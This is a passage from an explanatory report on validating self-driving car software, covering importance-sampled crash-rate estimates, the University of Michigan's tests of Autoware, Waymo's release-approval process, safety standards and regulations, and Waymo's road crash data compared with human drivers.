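Testing for 10,000 miles produces about 100 crashes, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0003 / 10,000 = 3 crashes per million miles. The relative error is still about 10%, but the test is 3,300 times shorter.

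The estimate is unbiased: if engineers repeated the test many times, the average result would be the true rate. Behaviour x occurs with probability q(x) and is weighted by P(x)/q(x), so q cancels out and leaves P(x). This works for any q, as long as the simulator can produce every behaviour that leads to a crash.

### When the weights go wrong

The short test works well because every crash has the same weight. *Importance Sampling for Event Discovery via Guesswork* (2026) calls the choice of the sampling distribution q the key design problem, and a poor choice can make an unbiased estimate useless.

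Suppose that of the 3 crashes per million miles, 2 involve cut-ins and the third happens when someone runs a red light. The engineers concentrate on cut-ins, and their simulator makes red-light running a hundred times rarer than in real traffic. The red-light crash now happens once in 100 million simulated miles and has a weight of 100. In 9,999 out of 10,000 tests of 10,000 miles each, it never happens, and the estimate is about 2 per million. In the remaining test it happens once, and the estimate is about 10,000 per million. The average of these estimates is exactly 3, but none is near 3. The usual estimate also looks trustworthy, because all the crashes it is based on have the same weight.

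If a heavily weighted crash does occur, engineers can measure the damage by calculating an effective number of crashes:

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

For 100 crashes with equal weights, the effective sample size is 100. If one crash weighs 100 times as much as each of the others, the effective sample size falls to about 4, and the relative error rises from 10% to about 50%.

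Long simulated drives make this worse, because the weight of a drive is the product of the weights for each decision the other drivers make. If the simulator doubles or halves the probability of each of 20 decisions, the weight of a drive can range from about a millionth to about a million.

One precaution is to leave some of the traffic unaltered. If a tenth of the simulated miles follow ordinary traffic, q is never less than a tenth of P, so no weight can exceed 10. This prevents absurdly high estimates, but the red-light crash in the example would still turn up only about once in 9 million miles.

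Engineers can also train a model to predict which situations will make the software fail, then sample those situations more heavily. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) did this for simple simulated systems, including one car following another. Its estimate improved much faster with extra samples than the estimate from plain simulation. But in one test, the predicted failure region left out some real failures, the kind of omission that leads to the red-light problem.

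### Searching for the most likely crash

Adaptive stress testing uses a simulator to find the most likely way for a system to fail. Lee (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, demonstrated it on a prototype system for preventing aircraft collisions. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, applied it to a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing at 25 mph. At each step, a neural network chose how the pedestrians would accelerate and how wrong the car's measurements of them would be. It trained by reinforcement learning with these rewards:

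- a small penalty for each step, which grew as the pedestrian's movement or the measurement error became more unusual;
- no further penalty if the car hit someone;
- a penalty of at least 10,000 if the run ended without a collision, with more added the farther the car was from the pedestrian.

The network therefore learnt to cause a collision with the least unusual behaviour it could find. The driving software ignored anyone who wasn't yet in the road, so the search caused collisions by having pedestrians move quickly off the kerb. These collisions show only that the search works, because Koren and colleagues were not trying to build safe driving software.

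In its basic form, adaptive stress testing tends to find crashes that no driver could have avoided, and to find the same kind repeatedly. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) reduced both problems in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* by building knowledge about driving into the method's rewards.

The result is a scenario that engineers can study and fix, but it isn't a crash rate. Suppose the most likely crash for each of two software releases has a probability of one in a billion per mile. If the first release can crash only in that way and the second can crash in 3,000 equally likely ways, the search would find the same probability for both, even though the second would crash 3 times per million miles. *Certifiable Failure Rate Validation using Importance Sampling + Deep Learning* (2025), a set of lecture slides, treats finding a failure, finding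 the most likely failure and estimating the failure probability as separate goals.

Lee's version for comparing two systems may be more useful to a company that updates its software often. It searches for situations where one system fails and the other doesn't, so it can look directly for dangers that an update introduced.

### The University of Michigan's tests

A group led by Henry Liu at the University of Michigan has done some of the best-known work on estimating crash rates with importance sampling. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of Rarity" for Autonomous Vehicles*, argued that a neural network learns very slowly from most driving data because it contains almost no information about crashes. In 2023, Shuo Feng, Liu and colleagues published a method in *Nature* to address this problem, called dense reinforcement learning. They removed the uneventful stretches from the data and trained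 the simulated traffic only on the moments that mattered for safety. The simulated drivers learnt when a dangerous manoeuvre would test the self-driving car.

The group tried this with real cars on two test tracks, surrounded by virtual traffic. Michigan Engineering's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023) reports that the method reduced the test miles needed by 99.99%. NSF's *Researchers leverage AI to accelerate driverless vehicle testing* explains that the study mainly covered road geometry and moving objects and left weather for later.

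In October 2026, Liu, Wang and colleagues proposed a complete test that an outside body could give to any self-driving car without seeing its code. The test has two parts, a competency test and a statistical driving test. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* describes the method, and *Part II* reports the results of testing Autoware.Universe, a free driving system that many researchers use.

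**The competency test** resembles a human driving test. It covers 14 skills, such as responding to a car that cuts in or turning right into traffic. The researchers used recordings of human driving to grade each situation by how sharply the car would have to react. A cut-in that requires braking at less than 2 m/s² is low-risk, and one that requires 4.4 to 7.1 m/s² is high-risk. They left out trivial cases and cases in which no car could avoid a collision, then ran each of the remaining 783 three times in simulation. The car fails a skill if it collides in any of that skill's runs.

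Autoware passed 6 of the 14. It coped with cut-ins, following another car, a car drifting over from the next lane, a pedestrian on a crossing, a stopped car partly blocking the lane, and traffic lights. It failed the other eight:

| Failed skill | Runs ending in a collision |
|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk | 79% |
| Oncoming car drifting into the lane | 71% |
| Another car turning left across its path | 56% |
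| Another car merging into a roundabout | 46% |
| Turning right | 32% |
| Merging into a roundabout | 7% |
| Another car turning right in front of it | 3% |
| Turning left across traffic | 3% |

A pass means only that the car didn't hit anything. Autoware passed the traffic-light test even though it overshot the stop line every time it stopped, by up to 1.6 metres. It also passed the partly blocked lane test, but in a third of the runs it drove past without stopping, once with only 24 centimetres to spare.

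The researchers aim for 95% confidence that a car has each skill whose tests it passes. This figure relies on their assumption that a car that passes one case will also pass similar ones. Autoware passed all 36 cut-in cases, but without that assumption, passing 36 cases chosen at random would show only that it fails fewer than about 8% of such cut-ins.

The verdicts may also depend on the details of the test. In an earlier version of the study, released in May 2025 under the same main title (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025), Autoware also passed six tests, but not the same six. It failed on cut-ins and on cars drifting from the next lane, and it passed on turning left and merging into a roundabout. By 2026, the researchers had changed the number of cases for three of those four skills.

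**The statistical driving test** estimates a crash rate. The researchers simulated Mcity, the university's test track, which has three roundabouts and six junctions with traffic lights. They filled it with simulated human drivers, each with a small chance of ignoring a nearby car for a while, as a distracted person might. These drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 for real drivers in Michigan.

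They then used importance sampling to make the traffic more dangerous. At each moment, the software gives every possible manoeuvre by a nearby vehicle a score:

score = (chance of the manoeuvre in ordinary traffic) × (chance that it would cause a crash)

Suppose a car alongside has a 1 in 1,000 chance of cutting in, and a cut-in would cause a crash half the time. Multiplying the two gives a score of 0.0005. A car behind has a 1 in 100 chance of braking late, which would cause a crash 1% of the time, so its score is 0.0001. The software picks the car alongside because its score is higher, and makes it more likely to cut in. The other cars drive normally, so their decisions don't affect the weights, which helps keep the weights from varying too widely.

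Autoware drove about 3,500 laps, which took around 936 hours on several cloud servers. It crashed an estimated 3.01 times per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. Liu and colleagues discuss this estimate without giving a margin of error. The 2025 version of their paper reports the same crash rate, laps and hours, so the tested software was at least 17 months old in October 2026.

The test also exposed faults that nobody had designed a scenario for. When another car edged slightly into its path in a small roundabout, Autoware sometimes planned a new route and then got stuck. The researchers reported this and the developers fixed it. Autoware also once stopped in a junction on a green light because it expected a car facing a red light to drive through.

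Even after reasonable corrections to the factor of 1,000, Autoware would still crash far more often than human drivers. If Michigan's figure includes only reported crashes, the true human rate may be about twice as high, judging by Kalra and Paddock's national estimates, and the factor would be nearer 500. Little can be inferred from this result about commercial robotaxis, though, and the researchers note that Autoware may not match systems like Waymo's.

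It also gives little evidence of how well the method would work on a good driver. At 3 crashes per thousand miles, plain simulation would find 100 crashes in about 33,000 miles, so testing Autoware hardly required importance sampling. A car that crashes a few times per million miles would be a harder test. The software's score estimates the chance of a crash using a model of a human driver in place of the car under test. A good self-driving car may fail mainly in situations that people handle easily. The score would then direct the simulator away from those failures, and the few it produced could have large weights.

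The track tests were much smaller. The researchers drove a real Lincoln running Autoware around Mcity among virtual cars. The Lincoln had several kinds of virtual crash, similar to those in the simulation. They also put a Tesla Model 3 through two of the competency tests. In one, a robotic platform carrying a dummy car turned left across the Tesla's path. In the other, a platform carrying a dummy child crossed the road away from a crosswalk. The Tesla, driving at about 20 mph, avoided a collision in all ten cases.

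The test usefully shows that outsiders can test a commercial car without the maker's help, but it is weak evidence about the Tesla. A car that hit the dummy in a quarter of such cases would still have about a 6% chance of avoiding it ten times in a row. The test covered two of the 14 skills at one speed, and the car ran software version 12.5.5, the same version as in the 2025 paper.

### Unbiased, but only for the simulated traffic

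Liu and colleagues are mathematically right to call their crash rate unbiased, but only for the simulated traffic. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, an earlier proposal from 2018, explicitly defines the probability of an accident relative to an assumed distribution of traffic behaviour, the P in the formula above.

If P is wrong, the estimate is wrong too. In the cut-in example, suppose real drivers cut in dangerously twice every 10,000 miles instead of once. The true rate is then 6 crashes per million miles, but the simulator will still estimate 3. Running it for longer makes engineers more confident in that estimate without correcting the error.

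The close match between 2.93 and 3.00 doesn't rule this out, because the researchers tuned their simulated drivers to real crash statistics. They repeatedly adjusted the probability of each kind of human error and reran the simulation until its crashes resembled the real ones. The match therefore shows that the tuning worked, but it isn't an independent test of the traffic model.

Human crash statistics also can't show how often drivers do things that cause problems only for software. A human driver in the roundabout would barely notice another car edging over slightly, so this almost never leads to a crash between humans. The simulator could produce it ten times too often or too rarely and still match the human crash rate, but that error could greatly change the result for Autoware.

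Errors can also come from outside the traffic model. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) argues that existing simulations of dangerous situations are biased in how people behave, how vehicles move and how often situations occur. Liu's Michigan team also bypassed perception by giving Autoware the exact position of every object, both in simulation and in the Lincoln. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) found that perception errors significantly affect the accident rate, and warned that some of the numbers needed to model such risks may be hard to measure because the events are so rare. Liu's team acknowledges that it left out perception and that human behaviour is difficult to simulate realistically.

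Engineers can at least find out how much a doubtful assumption about P matters without running the simulation again, because P appears only in the weights. If dangerous cut-ins might be twice as common as they thought, they double the weight of each cut-in crash from 0.0003 to 0.0006, and the estimate for the same 10,000 miles rises from 3 to 6 crashes per million miles. A company could publish the range of crash rates that results from plausible versions of P, which would be more informative than a single unbiased figure. But reweighting can't correct for a situation that the simulator never produced, because there is no crash to reweight.

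## How does a company decide that a software release is safe enough?

A simulated crash rate is only one of the results a company has to weigh before it puts new software in its cars. Waymo published its procedure in May 2025. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes twelve criteria and explains who makes the decision. According to *Safe to Deploy*, Waymo's announcement of the paper, the company does this kind of review before major changes such as a safety-relevant software update, a move into a new area or a new type of vehicle.

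Suppose Waymo has retrained its planner and wants the new release to drive in denser fog than the old one.

### The twelve criteria

| What Waymo examines | Criteria |
|---|---|
| How the car drives | Collision avoidance testing, predicted collision risk, impeded progress, road-rule compliance, interactions with vulnerable road users, high-severity assessment |
| Whether engineers have found and dealt with dangers | System safety, cybersecurity, verification and validation, conservative severity estimates, risk management |
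| What happens after release | Field safety |

To assess collision avoidance, engineers compare the release with NIEON, the model of an always attentive driver, in groups of simulated emergencies. If, in one group, the release avoids 12 collisions that NIEON has, but has 9 that NIEON avoids, it is 3 collisions ahead. In 2022, Waymo required its software to at least match NIEON in every group. The 2025 paper states only that the minimum score varies between groups.

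Since these tests don't give a crash rate, Waymo also predicts how many collisions per million miles the release will have at each level of severity, and compares these predictions with rates for human drivers, adjusted for similar driving. The predictions combine real collisions and near-collisions from testing and earlier releases with simulations of what could have happened.

Suppose human drivers have 4 injury collisions per million miles, and a company uses 5 million miles of data on the release to predict 10 such collisions over that distance, or 2 per million. A count of 10 is compatible with a true average of about 5 to 18, so the release's rate is probably between 1 and 3.7 per million, which is below the human rate. But the same data provide little information about the worst collisions. If human drivers cause 0.2 serious injuries per million miles and the data contain none, the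 release's rate could still be as high as 3/5 = 0.6 per million, three times the human rate.

The high-severity assessment helps to fill this gap. Engineers list the situations that could foreseeably cause serious injury, check how many of them the tests cover, and examine how the release behaves in them. They consider conflicts that the Waymo car starts as well as those it responds to. They also judge how many dangerous situations remain unknown, using evidence such as how often new ones turn up. If 5 out of 1,000 severe conflicts were each the only one of their kind, a standard estimate would put the chance that the next is of a new kind at about 5 in 1,000. Favarò and colleagues call Waymo's assessment qualitative and don't give a calculation.

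A car can also break traffic laws without hitting anyone, so engineers turn each applicable law into requirements they can test. The release has to reach minimum scores in groups of scenarios. For the most important rules, engineers also compare the software's performance on real or simulated drives with a target, and they examine a sample of the violations individually.

Such a target can be a rate per mile or per encounter, and a low rate per mile can hide a high rate per encounter. Suppose a car meets a school bus with flashing lights once in 5,000 miles and wrongly passes one bus in 50. The car commits only one violation in 250,000 miles, but it drives past 2% of these buses, when children may be crossing.

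The impeded progress criterion covers cars that stop or slow down for no good reason, or get stranded and need someone to fetch them. This can be dangerous, especially near fast roads. For the vulnerable road users criterion, Waymo collects the results on pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists from all the other criteria and looks at them together.

The second group of criteria mainly checks whether engineers have done their work thoroughly. They have to analyse possible hazards, from a failed part to foreseeable misuse, and test the requirements that follow. They rate each bug by the worst harm it could plausibly cause, even if it was harmless when they found it. A risk that remains above "very low" after they have tried to reduce it becomes an "escalated issue", which needs review, approval and a solution within a time limit. A release can apparently go ahead while some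 of these issues are open.

Field safety work starts once the release is on the road. Staff look for new dangers and can suspend part or all of the service. They investigate concerns from people including employees, passengers, suppliers and the public, according to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations*.

### Who approves the release

Favarò and colleagues describe three levels of responsibility. Each testing method has an owner, who knows its technical details. A steering committee of senior technical and managerial staff reviews the owners' work. The Safety Board, which in 2020 consisted of executives from safety, engineering and product teams, makes the final decision. The release with the new fog capability would go through these steps:

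1. The method owners recommend targets, the steering committee reviews them, and the Safety Board approves or changes them.
2. After the tests, each owner writes a report on the release and presents it.
3. The committee considers all the reports and drafts a recommendation.
4. The board decides whether to approve the release and under what conditions.

Setting the targets first makes it harder to adjust them to fit disappointing results.

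The conditions are an important part of the approval. The board could approve the new planner but leave out the denser fog. It could also cap the fleet's total mileage, allow fewer miles in a foggy city, or send the release to a few cars before the rest. These limits reduce the harm that a mistaken approval could do, because

expected serious injuries = injuries per mile × miles driven

Suppose engineers believe the release will cause between 0.05 and 0.5 serious injuries per million miles. With a cap of 2 million miles, the expected number of serious injuries is at most one. Over 50 million miles, it could be as high as 25.

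A cap on the fleet's mileage gives Waymo time to compare the release's performance with the predictions, but it doesn't make any individual mile safer. Even at the higher rate, the fleet has a 37% chance of driving its first 2 million miles without causing a serious injury. During the early rollout, Waymo therefore has to rely mostly on less serious events to learn whether its predictions were wrong.

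### Why there is no pass mark

Favarò and colleagues publish none of the targets, and their paper prints "X%" in place of the threshold for the high-severity assessment. They refer readers to earlier papers for how Waymo sets some of its targets. They argue that companies and regulators should first agree on what to measure, and then agree on minimum values together. This is a good reason for Waymo not to set the industry's standard alone, but it doesn't explain why Waymo can't publish its own targets as an example.

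The paper also has no formula for combining the twelve results. Favarò and colleagues write that nobody can yet reliably add up risks from such different sources, so the committee and the board use judgement. No criterion automatically outranks the others, and a single poor result rarely determines the decision, although individual events have blocked or restricted deployments in the past. Waymo often uses a new criterion only for information at first and makes it part of the formal review later.

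Because release decisions involve judgement, two competent boards could read the same reports and reach different decisions. They might disagree, for example, about a release that halves the predicted collision rate but narrowly misses its target for yielding to pedestrians. An outsider would have no rule to check either decision against.

Philip Koopman, an engineering professor who specialises in the safety of self-driving cars, has for years criticised how the industry makes such decisions. He and William Widen, a law professor, argued that a low average injury rate isn't enough. They want a car to be at least as safe as human drivers in comparable conditions, to avoid driving negligently or shifting risk onto vulnerable people, and to conform to industry standards.

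Waymo partly agrees. Favarò and colleagues, citing Koopman and Widen, reject the choice between average injury rates and behaviour in individual events as a false one, and they use both. The harder disagreement is about whether a good result in one area can make up for a bad one in another. Koopman (2025), in *What's Missing From Computer-Based System Safety?*, treats safety as a set of constraints to satisfy rather than a total risk to minimise. On that view, the release that misses its pedestrian target isn't ready, however few collisions it has overall. Under Waymo's procedure, the board may reject that release but doesn't have to.

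Koopman (2024) also objected that no rule required independent technical oversight, and urged companies to state their release criteria in advance and track the results. Waymo does the first of these internally, since the board approves the targets in advance, but outsiders can't tell whether a release met its targets or whether Waymo has lowered a target since the previous release.

BMW relies more on calculation. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company estimated the residual risk of its first Level 3 system, which drives by itself but can ask the driver to take over. BMW measured how often each part fails, then simulated how those failures would combine in dangerous situations.

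In a simplified example, a car brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of its three sensors detect the person. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians. A cautious estimate adds one to each number of misses and two to the number of encounters, which gives failure probabilities of 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If the sensors fail independently, the probability that at least two fail together is

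p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 0.000011

To reach the same estimate by testing only the complete system, engineers would need about 100,000 successful stops, or 100 times as much data.

The saving depends on the sensors failing independently. If one encounter in 10,000 happened in conditions that blinded two sensors at once, the true failure probability would be ten times higher. Werling and colleagues also warn that their numerical examples aren't fully realistic, so the paper doesn't give BMW's actual risk figures either. The BMW system's task is much easier, since it drives only in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. Waymo may well be right that nobody can calculate a comparable total for a taxi that drives all over a city.

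### What a safety case adds

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Building a credible case for safety*, by Favaro, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, presents Waymo's approach to making one for cars without a human driver.

Waymo distinguishes its safety case from its safety framework. The framework consists of the principles, tests and decision procedures that staff apply to each release. The safety case is the argument that this framework works, meaning that if staff apply it properly, each release will be free of unreasonable risk. The argument has a main branch for each of the twelve criteria, containing claims that the criterion is reasonable and that Waymo's method can show whether a release meets it. For collision avoidance, one such claim might be that the simulator is accurate enough.

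This arrangement suits a company that often updates its software, because staff can presumably approve a new release without rewriting the whole argument. But it also means that a sound safety case doesn't prove that any particular release is safe, because staff could still misjudge the fog tests, for instance.

Waymo tries to limit bias by having safety experts write the safety case separately from the people who designed or ran the tests. The people responsible for the methods then check it for accuracy, and another internal reviewer looks for bias. This is better than letting people assess their own work, but it isn't outside oversight.

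A more basic difficulty, according to Koopman, is that the usual definition of a safety case refers to "a given operating environment", while a self-driving car's surroundings keep changing and nobody can describe them completely. If scooters become common in a city after Waymo has made its safety case, the argument may no longer be sound.

According to Favarò and colleagues, two self-driving truck companies have also published parts of their process. Aurora has described the structure and topics of its safety case, and Gatik has published a framework for assessing its own. Favarò and colleagues found that earlier publications left open how a company should use the concept of "unreasonable risk" to decide whether to release software, and their paper tries to answer that question.

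### What outside auditors examined

Waymo (2024) reported that TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company, had reviewed Waymo's programme for working with police, firefighters and other emergency responders. A year later, TÜV SÜD completed audits of Waymo's safety case programme and of its remote assistance, which lets a car ask a person for information in an unusual situation.

Waymo (2025) reports that the auditors assessed its safety case by reading its policies on creating claims, finding evidence and managing the process, and by interviewing staff to check that Waymo follows those policies. They concluded that the safety case programme meets the international standard ISO 15026-2 and the guidance of the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group. They also spent several days watching Waymo's remote assistance operation.

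These audits make it more likely that Waymo does what its documents describe, but Waymo's announcement doesn't mention any check of a crash prediction, a target or the car's driving. A company could follow an excellent procedure for assembling evidence and still set its targets too low. An auditor could address this by recalculating the results for one release and comparing them with the targets the board approved.

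### Four standards and one hidden child

Four standards cover different parts of a company's argument. They would apply to a child stepping out from behind an SUV roughly as follows:

| Standard | Main subject | A problem it covers |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults in hardware and software | The computer crashes before the car can brake |
| ISO 21448 | Systems that work as designed but not well enough | Perception doesn't recognise a half-hidden child |
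| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety of AI components | The training data include too few half-hidden children |
| UL 4600 | The safety case as a whole | Nobody has shown that the car handles such situations acceptably |

ISO 26262 requires engineers to identify hazards, grade them by risk, and design and test protections against faults. It assumes that the specification is safe. In an example from Werling and colleagues, driving into a pothole too fast doesn't count as a malfunction if nobody has specified that the car should adapt its speed to potholes. The standard also calls for engineers to fix every error they find, which doesn't work for perception. If a car has to locate every pedestrian within 50 metres to the nearest metre, thorough testing will always find cases where it fails.

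ISO 21448 fills part of this gap. It requires engineers to study the situations in which perception or decision-making falls short, and to keep improving the system after release. For cars that don't rely on a driver's attention, it suggests dividing the acceptable risk of the whole car into performance targets for its parts. Werling and colleagues complain that it is vague about how. ISO/PAS 8800 applies the earlier standards to machine learning, with more attention to data and development tools, but it assumes the targets for the AI component already exist. A company could therefore follow all three standards and still have no accepted way to calculate how often its pedestrian detector may fail.

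UL 4600 requires a safety case with explicit goals, arguments and evidence. It doesn't prescribe a design process or testing method, so companies can support the same claim with very different evidence.

### California

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) made a safety case mandatory in April 2026. The official text, *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, requires a description of the case and its evidence. The case must cover functional safety, safety of the intended function, AI safety, cybersecurity and day-to-day operation. The ISO standards above cover the first three. The DMV can consult outside experts when it reviews the case.

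Companies also have to test on public roads. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) sets out the sequence for cars: 50,000 miles with a test driver, then 50,000 without one, then an application to carry the public. Driving 50,000 miles without a crash would show with 95% confidence only that the car crashes fewer than 60 times per million miles. That limit is about 30 times human drivers' rate of reported crashes in Kalra and Paddock's figures. The test miles can expose a badly flawed system, but most of the evidence that a system is safe has to come from the safety case.

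The DMV approves the application if the testing satisfies the department that the software poses no unreasonable risk. The rules don't define "unreasonable", as the law firm Covington points out in *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), so the department has to use judgement, as Waymo's board does.

A company needs a new approval for any of seven changes: a different automation level, a new type of road, a top speed more than 15 mph higher, a new area, fewer restrictions on driving conditions, a new vehicle model, or different days or hours. To get it, the company has to submit an updated safety case and, for cars, complete another 25,000 test miles. The list doesn't include software updates, even those that replace the whole planner.

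The denser fog might not need approval either. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026) describes the domain that the DMV had approved by November 2025, which included all road types, speed limits and hours, and all rain and fog, but not widespread snow or ice. Within that domain, Waymo decides which conditions each release may drive in. The DMV can later restrict the fleet's size, its hours or the types of road it uses. CBS News reported such a restriction in November 2026, the order that barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways.

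Robotaxi companies also need permission from the California Public Utilities Commission. Waymo wrote a letter seeking approval of its updated passenger safety plan after the DMV allowed it to expand to places including San Diego and Sacramento and to use a new vehicle. The plan covers matters such as rider support and emergencies and doesn't involve retesting the driving software.

### Federal, UN and other national rules

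The US federal government doesn't require a safety case or a driving test before a company deploys self-driving software. New vehicles must meet federal equipment standards or have an exemption. According to Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Crash Avoidance Standards for Autonomous Vehicles*, many of those standards were written when every vehicle had a human driver. Companies can publish safety self-assessments, but NHTSA doesn't require or approve them.

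NHTSA's *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (2025) proposed a voluntary national programme in January 2025. Participants would have had to provide an independent assessment of their safety case, according to PolicyRisk's *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program*. NHTSA withdrew the proposal on June 26, 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The agency still requires companies to report crashes, so the federal government gets most of its evidence after deployment. In mid-2026, Congress was considering bills that could create a national framework, according to Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026).

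The United Nations rules adopted in June 2026 require much more. Manufacturers need a safety case, an audited safety management system covering the software's whole life, and a plan for monitoring cars after release. They must also combine virtual, track and road tests, according to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The rules set few fixed pass marks. According to a session report published by GlobalAutoRegs, a Japanese representative who helped lead the drafting explained that they rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests. The UN's approach is therefore close to Waymo's, except that a public authority reviews the evidence.

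The rules come in two versions, and neither applies everywhere. The first is a regulation under a 1958 agreement, whose members recognise each other's vehicle approvals. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated July 30, gave members six months to object. The regulation takes effect after that unless more than a fifth object, so it was not yet in force in early December 2026. The second, under a 1998 agreement, takes effect only through each country's own rulemaking, as Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains. The United States and China belong only to the 1998 agreement.

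The United Kingdom belongs to both, and Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, expects the new rules to help companies deploy there. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 allows the government to authorise a vehicle only if it can drive itself safely and legally. The Act aims for these vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. It leaves the details of the evidence to later regulations, so it does not itself require a safety case or a particular set of tests.

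China has relied on pilot schemes. Under national rules from November 2023, a car model must pass product tests and a safety assessment before the authorities admit it to a pilot scheme. The cars then start with trials on designated roads.

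## What has driving on public roads shown about these methods?

Waymo's cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to the end of June 2026, according to Waymo's public safety data. They drove these miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares its crashes with the number that average human drivers would have over the same distance in the same places:

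| Outcome of the crash | Waymo | Human drivers (expected) | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

The counts in the table come from the rates and percentages Waymo publishes. The ranges allow for chance in Waymo's count but treat the human rate as exact. In the top row, a count of three is compatible with a true average of up to about 8.8. That is only 15% of 58, so even this row has enough events to support a conclusion. The row may change slightly, because Waymo counts a crash as serious only once it has the police report, but dozens of reports would have to be missing to erase the difference.

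Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately because it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result. In *Rise of the machines*, an independent preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) found that human drivers were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over 222 billion miles in the areas where Waymo operated. As a rough comparison, human drivers would be in about six fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles at that rate. An equally dangerous fleet would have two or fewer about 6% of the time, so even a count of two wouldn't quite be convincing evidence that a fleet was safer. The IIHS researchers found no fatal crashes in Waymo's first 50 million driverless miles, but human drivers would have been in only about one over that distance.

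### Which crashes became rarer

The latest peer-reviewed study that Waymo cites is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025). It covers 56.7 million miles, up to January 2025, and sorts crashes into 11 types. The largest reduction came from collisions between vehicles at intersections, where Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). No type of crash was significantly more common for Waymo.

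The pattern is similar over nearly five times as many miles. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 that human drivers would have had. It had 7 with pedestrians, compared with 93, and 2 that involved no other road user, compared with 72. Rear-end crashes were reduced least proportionally, with 88 compared with 169, and they now make up almost half of all Waymo's injury crashes.

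This fits Waymo's simulations of the fatal crashes in Chandler, in which its software avoided or reduced the severity of every kind of collision except being hit from behind.

Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles ran into Waymo's cars 40% less often than they ran into human-driven ones, but that estimate is based on only 13 crashes, and its interval runs from 65% less often to 3% more often. A car that brakes abruptly could cause another vehicle to hit it from behind without being legally at fault. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, looked for signs of this in crash reports from several companies and found none. The test was indirect, since it relied on how often the cars were already stationary when another vehicle hit them.

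### Building the human benchmark

Comparing Waymo with human drivers is difficult because minor crashes are reported differently. Federal rules have required companies to report even trivial contact, while human drivers rarely report a scratch to the police. In 41% of Waymo's reported crashes (excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists), the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. Waymo therefore focuses on crashes that cause injuries or deploy airbags, and takes the human figures from police records and official estimates of miles driven. It makes three main adjustments.

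Federal researchers estimate that people don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police. Waymo corrects for this by raising the human injury-crash rate to 3.77 per million miles. If it does so by dividing the police-reported rate by 0.68, the uncorrected rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't correct the human rates for airbag and serious-injury crashes, which probably favours the human drivers in those comparisons.

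Waymo counts each of its own cars that crashes, so for a fair comparison it has to count each human-driven vehicle that crashes too, rather than each crash. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, that is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had a crash after 100 miles. Dividing the number of crashes by the miles driven would make human drivers look nearly twice as safe as they are.

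Crash rates vary by location, so Waymo weights the human rate for each small area by the miles its own cars drive there. Suppose human drivers have 2 injury crashes per million miles in the suburbs and 6 in the city centre, and do a quarter of their driving in the centre. Their average is 3. If Waymo does three quarters of its driving in the centre, the fair benchmark is 5.

The adjustment for location seems to matter most in San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues used whole urban areas without reweighting them. Dividing their police-reported injury rates by 0.68 gives 1.96 crashes per million miles for Phoenix and 2.54 for Los Angeles, almost the same as Waymo's benchmarks of 1.95 and 2.49. For San Francisco it gives 1.87, while Waymo's benchmark is 6.71, most likely because Waymo drives mostly on the city's dense central streets and the IIHS figure includes its suburbs. Adjusting for that is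 right in principle, but Waymo's 90% reduction in San Francisco then depends heavily on how well the adjustment works. Against the 1.87 figure, the reduction would be about 64%.

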